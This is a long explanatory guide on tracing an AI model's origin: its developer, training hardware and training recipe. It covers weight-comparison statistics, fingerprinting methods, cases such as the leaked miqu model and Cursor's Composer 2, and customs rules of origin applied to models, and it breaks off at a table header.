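# How to infer where an AI model came from: developer, training hardware and training method

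## What a model's origin consists of and what evidence there is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A model's origin, which researchers usually call its provenance, covers who trained it, what they started from, which machines they ran and what training material they used.

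Developers often disclose little about a model's origin, and what they disclose may be untrue. Hugging Face, a public repository, holds more than two million models, and the network equipment company Cisco points out that often nobody checks their descriptions. An uploader can describe an altered copy of someone else's model as "trained from scratch". A firm that believes the description may unknowingly take on security flaws or breach a licence. A model's origin can also cause a public dispute, as with the 2026 accusations against Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

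### How developers make a model, and what each stage leaves behind

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the making of a chat model into tokenization, pre-training, mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. Many developers also add preference training and reinforcement learning. Instella-MoE, a model from the chip maker AMD, is a useful example because *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) provides the data mixtures, the settings and a saved copy of the weights from every major stage.

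Building a model starts with data. For Instella, the team gathered 7.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of web pages, mathematics, code and science. The facts a model can state, the passages it can reproduce and the point where its knowledge stops all depend on this data. But developers draw on the same sources, so two models with similar knowledge may have nothing else in common. Much of Instella's text, for example, came from collections that NVIDIA, a rival chip maker, had published for anyone to use.

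A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary is distributed with the weights, and anyone who can see how a service counts tokens can partly reconstruct it. The tokenizer is poor evidence of a model's origin, though amateurs check it first because it is so accessible. AMD trained Instella's weights from scratch but used the tokenizer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Cisco notes that StableLM and Pythia also share a tokenizer but no weights, and for that reason leaves tokenizers out of the score its comparison tool computes.

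Base training, or pre-training, produces the base model and uses by far the most text. The developer fills the network with random numbers and then adjusts them step by step so that the network predicts the next token better. The random start matters to an analyst because its effects survive in the finished weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models of the same design on the same dataset, changing only the random start and the order of the data. Their tests found no link between the two, so similar training alone did not make the weights look related. Data order also leaves a trace, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that use a developer's record of that order to check whether another model was trained independently.

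Later training turns the base model into a product. For Instella, this began with mid-training on about 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning, followed by training to handle longer documents. Next came fine-tuning on about 2.9 million example conversations and preference training on 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. These stages shape how the model lays out an answer, what it calls itself and what it declines to do. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using refusal behaviour as a fingerprint, meaning a feature that a model already has and that models made from it tend to keep.

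At release, the developer either publishes the weights, with a configuration file, a prompt format and a description, or keeps the weights on a server and sells access through a programming interface (an API). File names, model identifiers and error messages come from this step and are easy to read and change.

### Three separate claims

Someone who asks where a model came from may want to know about its developer and lineage, its hardware and compute, or its recipe. Developer and lineage mean who trained the model and which earlier weights it descends from. Hardware and compute mean which chips it was trained on and how much calculation that took. The recipe is the data, the training methods and any use of other models' outputs.

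Evidence about one part of a model's origin can leave the other parts uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose a firm called Tarn Labs publishes a model named Heron, which it describes as its own work, trained on old chips and on examples written by its staff. An analyst downloads Heron and finds that its weights match those of Alder, a well-known public base model, far too closely for chance. The match establishes that Heron descends from Alder, so Tarn's description of it as "own work" is false or at least exaggerated. But the weights don't record which chips computed them, so Tarn may or may not have used the old ones. The match also doesn't show whether staff wrote the examples or copied them from a rival's chatbot. If an invoice later shows that Tarn rented two thousand new chips the spring it published Heron, its claim about the old chips becomes less credible, but the source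 of the examples is still unknown.

Instella is a real model with the same separation, though its developer, AMD, concealed nothing. AMD trained it on its own MI300X and MI325X chips without starting from another model's weights. The training recipe still depends on Chinese models, because the preference data consists of answers by two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each pair, the larger Qwen3-32B supplied the good answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B supplied the bad one.

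Most confusion over origin comes from mixing up derived and distilled models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, count a model as derived if someone made it by processing an existing model, for instance by further training or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. A distilled model, or student, learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher. It picks up some of the teacher's behaviour but need not contain any of its weights, so Zhu and colleagues treat a student trained from its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher. A developer accused of distillation therefore can't refute the accusation by showing that the two models' weights don't match, because that is evidence only against derivation.

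A model can be both derived and distilled. In the last stage of Instella's training, the student started from the weights of an earlier Instella version and learned from two Instella teachers. Definitions also vary, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. In a benchmark of 111 pairs, for example, Cisco counted a heavily shrunken, distilled model as related to its teacher, and Cisco's tool missed the relationship.

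Distillation is only one way for a model to contribute to another. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the documented ancestry of four unusually open releases, using an AI agent that reads papers, model descriptions and code. Among the links they verified, 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating, rewriting or filtering text, and only 28 passed weights from one model to another. Some of the links are very indirect. To build a mathematics collection, developers had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade texts for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades and used the classifier to choose web pages. Hugging Face then trained its model SmolLM3 on the collection. Llama's grades therefore influenced SmolLM3's training data, but none of Llama's weights entered SmolLM3 along this path.

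Such links leave little or no trace in the weights, and Adhikesaven and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover many of them without disclosure. Their counts are lower bounds because they could find only dependencies that somebody had documented. Even the developers concerned had not known about some of them.

### What the analyst has in hand

How much an analyst can do depends first on their access to the suspect model, the one whose origin is in question. An analyst with white-box access has the weights, while one with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. Hu and colleagues add a grey-box case, where the service also returns the probability of each token.

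The easiest case is a model with open weights released under a new name, because the analyst can compare its files directly with those of known models. The documentation that comes with the files is much less reliable. Cisco notes that uploaders can fake documentation and remove metadata, and that an analyst can't tell from a configuration file whether someone copied the weights, because the leading model families share the same architectural parts.

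The origin of an anonymous model behind an API is harder to infer. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, regularly lists models whose makers stay unnamed during a test period. One of them, Hunter Alpha, appeared on 11 March 2026. Many people thought it was DeepSeek's next model until it turned out to come from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, as The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported.

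Ox Alpha followed on 20 August. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), reported that users linked it to the GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai because of its tokenizer, error messages and some output habits. Within a week, the guesses conflicted. Сизов (2026), in *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, found a website whose guess had changed from GLM to an unreleased Microsoft model, and two Reddit posts that confidently disagreed about whether Ox Alpha was Chinese. No company had confirmed any of these guesses by then. Union Alpha appeared in September, again with no developer, size or training method disclosed, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*.

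*Stemma* (2026) describes a more disciplined method that needs only the ability to send queries, and warns that signals tied to particular replies can shift with the prompt or the way a provider deploys the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the provider of Ox Alpha kept every prompt. An analyst probing such a model should therefore assume that its maker can read the probes.

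Sometimes a product's name and seller are known, and only the underlying model is hidden. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer routed the product's network traffic through a program on his own computer and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Anyone can type an identifier, so the companies' confirmations were stronger evidence. Cursor confirmed the link within hours, and Moonshot AI also confirmed it, adding that Cursor had used the model under a commercial licence.

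Composer 2 also shows why a hardware claim should name the stage of training it refers to. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists NVIDIA B300 chips as the hardware for the company's continued pre-training of Kimi K2.5. That statement does not cover Moonshot AI's earlier training of the Kimi base, which a Cursor executive estimated accounted for about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2.

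### Leaked weights: the miqu case

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link soon appeared on the message board 4chan. The model did strikingly well on some tests. VentureBeat lists two early clues to its origin. It used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral, and one researcher wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Both clues were weak, since anybody can copy a format or invent a name. Some observers thought that Mistral itself had leaked the model.

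Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained where the files came from. He blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and described the files as a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark is a signal that a developer inserts in order to detect it later. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, Meta's open model, and finished its pre-training on the day it released Mistral 7B. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* gives the same account.

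A year later, Zhu and colleagues supplied evidence that did not depend on Mensch's word. They compared miqu's weights with those of Llama 2 70B and computed a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had started independently. It was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer's number format to hold. The same test on Llama 2 70B and the separately trained Llama 3.1 70B gave 0.571, which is no evidence of a shared origin.

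That result confirms the tie to Llama 2 but does not identify Mistral as the developer, because any company could have started from Llama 2. The public still relies on Mensch's admission for the developer's name. He mentioned only "our entire cluster" as the hardware and said nothing about the training data, so the hardware and training recipe remain unresolved even in this well-documented case.

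### Which evidence bears on which claim

The table shows how the main kinds of evidence relate to the three claims. "Provider logs" are the records of a company whose model may have been used as a teacher.

| Evidence | Developer and lineage | Hardware and compute | Recipe | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Strong on descent; names a developer only through a known relative | Model size helps to estimate compute; next to nothing on chips | Weak; a distilled model can look independent | White-box, plus the weights of known models for comparison |
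| Outputs | Moderate; habits and refusals suggest a family | Very weak; response speed reflects the serving chips, which may differ from the training chips | Moderate; likeness to a teacher may also come from shared data | Black-box; token probabilities help |
| Provider logs | Indirect; accounts may point to a developer | None | Strong on who collected a teacher's outputs, silent on what they did with them | The provider's cooperation or a legal order |
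| Chips | Indirect; shows who held them | Strong on make and type, weak on which model they trained | None | Physical access to the devices |
| Shipping and cloud records | Indirect; shows who bought or rented | Strong on type, number and dates; sets an upper limit on compute | None | Customs offices, sellers, cloud companies or courts |
| Documents and insiders | Can be decisive; can be false | Can be decisive; can be false | Often the only source on filters and judges | Public for papers and code; trust or legal protection for insiders |

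The strong entries for weights and for hardware records are in different columns, and usually different people can obtain them. Anyone with enough storage can compare open weights. Purchase records and server logs belong to companies, which may have reasons to share or withhold them. Even a complete set of records doesn't show that the chips in a building were used for a particular training run, or that a million collected answers were used to train a particular student model. AMD and Cursor named the chips used for Instella and Composer 2, so nobody had to infer that connection from records.

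## State the claim precisely: what customs rules of origin teach

People often call a model "Chinese" or "American" without saying what they mean. "Chinese" may mean that a Chinese company owns the model, that its base training took place in China, or that its weights descend from a Chinese base model. An analyst has to pick one of these meanings before starting work. Customs officers have dealt with the same problem for more than a century. A shirt may be sewn in Vietnam from Indian cloth made with American cotton, but the importer has to declare one country of origin, and the duty depends on which one.

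### How customs law picks one country

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Rules of Origin* sets out the basic principle. A good that comes entirely from one country, such as mined ore, is "wholly obtained" there and originates there. If several countries took part in making the good, its origin is the country where the last substantial transformation took place, meaning the last step that turned it into a new product.

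The treaty mentions three ways to decide whether a step is substantial:

- Change of tariff classification. Customs lists sort all goods under numbered headings. A step confers origin if the product falls under a different heading from its materials.
- Share of value. A country confers origin if it added at least a set percentage of the product's value.
- Named operation. The rule lists a particular manufacturing step, and the country where that step happened is the origin.

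Governments may choose among these methods, but the treaty requires them to be exact. Depending on the method, they must name the tariff headings, publish how they calculate the percentage, or specify the operation precisely. They must also define origin by what confers it, though they may list what does not confer it, mainly for clarification.

WTO members planned to agree on common rules of origin within three years. Japan's trade ministry, METI, later complained that no common international standards existed and that governments were increasingly using origin rules for protection. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *Rules of Origin* (2016), all governments accept the idea of substantial transformation but apply different methods. Two countries can therefore assign different origins to the same product without either making a factual mistake.

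### A cork and a flashlight

American courts use a broader test than any of the three methods. It goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Association v. United States* (1908). The brewer had imported corks from Spain, used them to seal bottles of beer for export, and asked for a refund of $27,000 in import duty. The law refunded duty on foreign materials used to manufacture goods for export, so the brewer argued that treating the corks had made them American manufactures.

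Workers sorted and branded the corks, blew out dust and insects, washed and steamed them, and dipped them in a bath of glycerine and alcohol whose proportions were a trade secret. The whole treatment took up to three days, and without the bath the beer would have tasted of cork. The court still refused the refund. It held that a treated cork "is still a cork", and that a new article must emerge, "having a distinctive name, character, or use".

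The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (2016) shows how a judge applies the test to assembly. Energizer assembled a military flashlight in Vermont from about fifty components, nearly all of them Chinese, and wanted it to count as American for government purchasing. Judge Mark Barnett considered name, character and use. Parts such as the lens and the switch lever kept their names in the finished flashlight, and assembly didn't change the shape or material of any part. Energizer objected that no part could work as a flashlight on its own, but Barnett held that the question was whether the parts already had a fixed use when they arrived, and he found that they did. Even the wires came cut to length. Assembly took about seven minutes, and Barnett ruled that the flashlight was Chinese.

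Energizer also pointed out that American production made up 45% of the flashlight's $23.55 cost. Barnett gave that figure little weight. Some American courts use added value as a cross-check, but another rejected it because two importers doing identical work could get different origins for their goods if they charged different prices.

The decision did not settle whether to apply the test to each component or to the product as a whole, which the law firm Barnes Richardson describes as a continuing dispute. The same problem matters for AI models. In Energizer's case, the fifty parts kept their individual names when they were assembled into a flashlight.

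### Software and chips

Software resembles an AI model more than a cork does. American customs rulings on the origin of software have depended on a single step, the software build, in which a program called a compiler turns human-readable source code into object code that a computer can run.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Certain Data Protection Software Products* (2016) covers four security products from the Malaysian firm e-Lock. Programmers wrote the source code in Malaysia, and engineers compiled it in the United States. Customs ruled that the products were American because, in its view, compiling the code changed its name from source code to object code, its character from computer code to finished software, and its use from instructions to an executable program.

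U.S. Customs and Border Protection repeated this reasoning nine years later in its *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025), about a program for moving documents between systems. Its maker, AvePoint, split the work between American and Chinese teams. Writing source code took 25% of all development hours, and four fifths of those hours were worked in China. The agency based the origin on the build, which took 15% of the hours and was done entirely in the United States. Counting total hours would have given the same answer, because 68% of them were worked in the United States. The e-Lock ruling is the stronger precedent because all the source code in that case was foreign.

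The law firm Steptoe criticised an earlier ruling because Customs had not explained why the build was so important. The criticism matters more for AI, because none of these rulings concerned a trained model and a model has no obvious equivalent of a build. Converting published weights into another file format looks a little like compiling, but the converted model does nearly the same things as before. If Customs treated conversion as a build, an American firm could change a Chinese model's country of origin to the United States with a few hours' work.

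For chips, the China Semiconductor Industry Association chose a different step, wafer fabrication. In an urgent notice on 11 April 2025, it advised importers to declare the place of fabrication as the origin of an integrated circuit, packaged or not, citing the change of tariff heading. A processor that NVIDIA designed in California and TSMC fabricated in Taiwan was therefore Taiwanese, and was not subject to China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods. A processor that Intel fabricated in Oregon was American even if a plant in Malaysia packaged it. An analyst who writes that a model "was trained on American chips" should say whether "American" refers to the designer or the factory.

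### One model, several answers

An invented example shows how a model's origin can depend on the test used. A Chinese company publishes an open base model, Willow. An American firm fine-tunes it into a chat model, Plover, using example answers bought from a French company, which generated them with its own model, Cedar. Training Willow cost $20 million. The American firm spent $4 million on its own training and staff, and $1 million on Cedar's answers.

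| Test | Origin of Plover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly obtained | None | Three countries contributed |
| Name, character or use | Open to argument | Depends on how far fine-tuning changed Willow |
| Change of heading, one heading for all language models | China | Willow and Plover fall under the same heading |
| Change of heading, separate headings for base and chat models | United States | Fine-tuning moved the model to a new heading |
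| Share of total cost | China, 80% | Counts what Willow cost to train |
| Share of what the American firm spent | United States, 80% | Willow was free to download |
| Named operation: base training | China | Willow's developer did it there |
| Named operation: last training step | United States | The American firm did it there |

The two value calculations give opposite results from the same facts, so a percentage means little without the method used to calculate it. The heading test is just as easy to manipulate, because tariff headings cover goods and there is no established list for models. Whoever wrote that list would determine the test's result.

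Lawyers could argue the name, character or use test either way. In favor of a substantial transformation, Willow only continues text, while Plover answers customers. A court might compare this to a case in which judges found that Hong Kong workers had substantially transformed Chinese cloth by cutting and sewing it into pillowcases. Against it, Willow's developer published the model for others to adapt, so its use was arguably fixed in advance, like that of Energizer's parts, and the architecture is unchanged. If the American firm supplied its changes as an adapter, a small separate file of extra weights, anyone could remove them. Barnett thought it relevant that someone could probably take the flashlight apart, whereas nobody could turn the pillowcases back into a bolt of cloth. A light fine-tune therefore looks more like the treated cork, but months of further training would be a stronger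 argument for substantial transformation.

No row gives France as the answer, even though Cedar wrote every example that taught Plover how to reply. A country label can therefore leave out the part of a model's training that most affects what users see.

### Origin rules written for models

In 2026, American agencies began writing origin conditions specifically for AI. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning those "developed and produced in the United States", and banned AI components that non-US entities had manufactured, developed or controlled. The clause mixes place with ownership, so a model that a French-owned company trained in Texas would meet the definition of an American system and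 still break the ban. Plover would probably have failed to comply because of Willow.

The law firm Baker Botts argued in *GSA’s New AI Clause* that the requirement had no workable definition. A revised draft widened the meaning of "large language model" to include the technical environment in which someone configures and runs the model, so the origin of that environment is also in question, as the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* shows. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA still objected, partly because the clause might exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The GSA issued its clause at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking, and Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave 19 October as its effective date. Contractors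 should work from the October version, since the agency changed the text after public comments.

The US Department of Commerce was more careful in its conditions for an AI export programme, published in the Federal Register (2026) in April, which set separate tests for different parts of a package. For hardware, at least 51% of the value should be American. Models are judged by ownership. US persons must own and control at least 51% of the entity that holds the intellectual property, and no "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may own or control it. An open-weight model with other foreign owners can still qualify if an eligible American-owned entity handles its deployment, fine-tuning, security and support.

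The department also excludes open-weight models "developed by" companies from countries of concern. This clearly excludes Willow. Plover has an American owner, but the ownership rules do not settle whether its developer is the American firm, the Chinese company or both. So although the rule is fairly detailed, it is unclear whether it excludes models like Plover, the most common kind of derived model.

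### "From scratch" in South Korea, and Composer 2

South Korea ran into the component problem in a government contest. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build a national foundation model. It wanted models built "from scratch", meaning that Korean teams had designed and pre-trained them themselves, and it ruled out models made by fine-tuning foreign ones.

One of the teams, Naver Cloud, entered a model that could also process images. Its vision encoder, the part that converts images into numbers for the language model, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had built the core language model itself. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver from the contest because the model did not meet the independence condition. The ministry said developers may use open-source technology but must at least reset the weights and train them from scratch.

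The ministry thus replaced a slogan with a named operation that an analyst can check. It also judged the model by its components, much as Barnett judged the flashlight. Under a whole-product test, Naver could have argued that most of the model was its own. It would have helped teams to know from the start whether "from scratch" covered every component. In the same contest, Upstage was separately accused of reusing a Chinese model's weights in Solar Open, which was a question of fact that weight comparison could address.

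Cursor's Composer 2 is descended from Kimi K2.5, and whether it counts as Cursor's own model depends on the test. The Cursor executive estimated that the Kimi base accounted for a quarter of the compute, so a share-of-compute test would make Composer 2 mostly Cursor's work. It would fail South Korea's condition because Cursor did not reset the weights, so "Cursor trained Composer 2" and "Composer 2 is a Kimi model" are both defensible.

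### Cisco's definition of derivation

Cisco has tried to settle such arguments with a written definition, the Model Provenance Constitution, which accompanies its tool for comparing models. Two models are related only if a chain of weight derivation connects them. Any one of five conditions is enough:

- a developer started training one model from the other's trained weights;
- a developer distilled one model from the other;
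- someone transformed the weights mechanically, for instance by quantizing, pruning, merging or converting them;
- the two files are identical;
- a series of such steps links the models.

Cisco also lists nine mechanisms that produce these links, including adapters and changes of vocabulary. It excludes eight kinds of case that only look like derivation. Three involve separate training: an independent reproduction of a known model, such as Open LLaMA and Llama 2; different sizes in one family, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B; and models such as T5 and mT5 that share a family name but were trained separately on different text. The others are a shared random seed, convergent architectures, coincidentally equal dimensions, a shared vocabulary and a shared training objective. Meta made both Llama 2 sizes, but neither descends from the other, so a finding of "no derivation" doesn't mean that two models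 have different developers.

This resembles the preferred structure in the WTO treaty, a positive definition clarified by a list of exclusions. It differs mainly in that customs origin can change. Once Chinese cloth has become a pillowcase in Hong Kong, its Chinese origin no longer counts. Under Cisco's definition, no later step removes a model's link to the earlier one, however much training a developer adds. That suits Cisco's purposes, because a security flaw or a licence duty can survive several rounds of modification.

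The weakest part is distillation, which Cisco counts as derivation despite defining derivation by weights. Zhu and colleagues do not count distillation on its own as derivation. Plover's link to Willow is certain under either definition. Its link to Cedar depends on whether training on a model's written answers is distillation or ordinary use of data. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data blurs this line and expects to revise the document.

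Cisco also accepts any of three kinds of evidence: documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent model and the method, direct checks of the weights, or third-party analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. Similar architectures and names are not enough. Cisco's own tool is less strict at one point. According to Cisco, its first stage can class two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, before it loads any weights.

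Cisco labels a pair of models independent in doubtful cases. It reasons that a false link leads directly to an accusation, while licence audits and manual review will catch a missed link. The second assumption is optimistic for an anonymous or stolen model, which may never go through an audit.

### Wording a claim that evidence can test

The customs cases and the model disputes suggest a form for origin claims:

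> [Exact model, version and date] [descends from the weights of / learned from the outputs of / was trained on] [named model, data or hardware] at [stage of training]. [The share, if the claim includes one, and how to calculate it.] The claim is wrong if [a specific observation].

The first field should identify a file by its hash (a short code computed from its contents) or a service by its name and the dates of the queries. If the model has several parts, the field should also name the part the claim is about. The claim should use only one of the template's three relations, since a single test rarely covers two. To fill in the last field, the analyst must decide before seeing the results what would count against the claim.

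The claim "Plover is really a Chinese model" can be split into several more precise statements. One is that the language-model weights in the Plover file of 3 May descend from Willow's. This is wrong if the two sets of weights are no more alike than those of separately trained models of the same design. Another is that Plover's fine-tuning data included answers by Cedar, which is wrong if the complete training set contains none. A third is that Plover's fine-tuning ran on NVIDIA chips in the United States, which is wrong if the cloud provider's records show that it ran elsewhere or on other hardware.

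## Compare the weights with those of known models

Anyone who can download both Plover and Willow can test whether one descends from the other. The analyst compares the files, then the design and tokenizer, then the weights, and finally the models' internal activity on a set of prompts. The early comparisons are quick and mostly help find candidate parents. The later ones can establish descent, provided the analyst knows how similar two unrelated models would be.

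### Files, design and tokenizer

Two weight files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same file, so comparing hashes can reveal a renamed copy. Different hashes are only weak evidence that two models are unrelated, because converting a file to another format or changing a single number changes its hash.

The configuration file lists the number of layers, their width and similar settings. If two models' settings match, the analyst can compare their weights position by position, but the match is not evidence of copying. Zhu and colleagues checked their independence test on 21 models that all have the Llama 7B architecture. These models come from six separate training efforts, and 141 of the 210 possible pairs, about two thirds, are unrelated.

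A shared tokenizer is also weak evidence that one model derives from another, and a different tokenizer doesn't rule it out, since a developer can replace the vocabulary and train further. All four of Cisco's errors on its 111 pairs came from rebuilt vocabularies or drastic shrinking. Overlap percentages also depend on which vocabulary is the denominator. When Upstage denied that Solar Open came from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said the two shared about 80,000 tokens, or 41%, while tokenizers of one family usually share more than 70%, according to Digital Today. The 41% is a share of Solar's 196,000 tokens, and the same overlap is 53% of GLM's roughly 150,000.

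Cisco's tool measures five features of the weights, including the geometry of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) and the direct similarity of corresponding layers. It combines them into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a match. It can also search a database of about 150 base models, which helps an analyst who has no candidate parent in mind. A score of 0.8 is not a probability, so the analyst needs a statistical test to estimate how often chance would produce such a match.

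### Why shuffling hidden units gives a valid p-value

A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing a feed-forward layer with thousands of hidden units. Each unit has a row of incoming weights and a column of outgoing weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their rows and columns, doesn't change what the model computes.

Zhu and colleagues build their test on this fact. Before training, the developer draws the weights of all units from the same random distribution. Common training algorithms such as Adam treat units the same regardless of their position, so shuffling the units before training gives the same finished model as shuffling them afterwards. Every order of the units in a finished model was therefore equally likely.

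Suppose an analyst has a known model A and a suspect B. The analyst makes 99 copies of A, each with its units shuffled differently, and measures how similar each copy is to B. If A and B started independently, the original A is just one of 100 interchangeable versions, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most similar to B. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, unit 5 of B is still a slightly changed unit 5 of A, and the original order beats every shuffled one. With T copies, of which k are at least as similar to B as the original is, the p-value is

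> p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies it can't fall below 0.01, and a smaller value would take many more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues avoid this cost with a second version. For each block, a matching algorithm pairs every unit of A with one unit of B so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. In unrelated models the result is a random pairing. In related ones, unit 1 tends to go with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to that pattern:

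> r = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the distance between the positions of the two partners in pair i. A perfect pairing gives r = 1, and a random one gives a value near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√h. Each block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, so the standard deviation is about 0.008, and even a correlation of 0.05 would be six standard deviations from zero. The units of each block can be shuffled separately, so the blocks give independent p-values, which Fisher's method combines into one.

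The guarantee against false alarms depends on assumptions about only one of the two models. Its starting weights and training must not favour any unit because of its position. A developer who knows this about its own model can test another developer's model without trusting that developer. The assumption would fail if training set each unit's learning rate according to its position. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, needs an extended proof, which the paper supplies.

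The test also needs two models of the same architecture, with the suspect's units still in their inherited order. If someone has shuffled the units, the test will probably miss the link. So a tiny p-value is strong evidence of a connection, but a large one is weak evidence of independence if the suspect's maker had a reason to hide the connection.

Zhu and colleagues identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs they tested. Comparing Llama 2 7B with its fine-tuned descendants gave p-values as tiny as miqu's, even for Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Comparing it with the separately trained Open LLaMA gave a p-value of 0.36. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable, because Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, appeared less similar to it than the original, independently trained Llama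 did.

A tiny p-value indicates that two models are related, but not which one came from the other. Code Llama and Vicuna 1.5 count as related because both descend from Llama 2, although neither came from the other. To claim that model B descends from model A, the analyst also has to rule out that A descends from B or that both descend from a third model, for example by checking release dates or saved copies of earlier weights.

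### A variant for altered models

The variant handles shuffled units and changed architectures. In most current models, the feed-forward layer has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and multiplies their results unit by unit. Anyone who reorders the gate weights must apparently reorder the up weights in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The analyst runs text through both models, pairs their units once by the gate results and once by the up results, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if one model is a disguised copy of the other, but they agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

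Zhu and colleagues have no proof that this variant gives exact p-values. But its values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the 141 unrelated pairs, as p-values should be, and were extremely small for every related pair. They stayed that small when the team replaced feed-forward layers in Vicuna, one at a time, with layers twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the originals.

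The variant can also compare single blocks, which helps when a developer has reused only part of a model, as in Naver's case. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B. The test showed which of the larger model's 32 blocks probably supplied the 28 blocks of the smaller one. It also indicated that the 8,192 units Meta kept in the first block were spread throughout the original layer.

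For two models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, the variant gave p-values of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 at four stages of training. The last would count as significant at the usual 5% level, even though the models are independent by construction. When one model does descend from another, the p-value is usually far smaller, so an analyst can set a much stricter threshold and miss few real links.

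### Matrix products and computational trajectories

Other methods give a similarity score instead of a p-value. HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) compares products of weight matrices. In a standard attention layer, which is the part of a block that relates tokens to one another, the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K affect the output through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If someone shuffles the columns of both matrices with the same permutation P, the product becomes W_Q P Pᵀ W_Kᵀ, which equals the original because Pᵀ reverses the shuffle. The analyst computes such products for both models and takes their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers in the same proportions and near 0 for unrelated lists.

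*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested HuRef on shuffled copies of Qwen2.5-7B. HuRef's score stayed at 1.00, while the score from directly comparing the weights fell to 0.09. Long further training lowered HuRef's score, as the table below shows.

One response is to compare activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt, because they don't depend on how the weights are stored. But unrelated models also have similar activations. Tang and colleagues applied the usual measure, centred kernel alignment, to random numbers standing in for activations from 200 prompts in 8,192 dimensions, and got 0.976. A corrected formula lowered this to 0.001, but seven unrelated trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The same designs with random weights averaged 0.46, so the trained models had most likely become alike by learning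 from similar text. One small Qwen3 model was closer to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model than to its own chat version.

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, looks at how activations change from layer to layer. A model passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, up through its layers, and each layer alters it. For each of 200 prompts, the analyst records the hidden state h at the last token and computes three numbers per layer:

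- the size of the change relative to the state, ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖;
- the difference between this figure and the one for the layer before;
- the total distance from the starting state, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖.

If a state of length 10 moves by 2, the first number is 0.2. If the first number was 0.25 at the previous layer, the second is −0.05. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so shuffling the weights doesn't change them. The analyst then subtracts each layer's average over all prompts, which removes what every prompt has in common, and puts the three numbers on a common scale. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models over all prompts and layers, and models that score 0.5 or more count as related.

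At that cutoff, the method classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly. HuRef classified no unrelated pairs as related but missed 6% of the related pairs. REEF, an established activation method, classified every unrelated pair as related. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven model families, which can form just 21 combinations, so the perfect result is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Unrelated pairs also averaged 0.25, not zero.

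These are some of the scores for models with known parents:

| Derived model | What its makers did | Direct cosine | HuRef | Trajectory |
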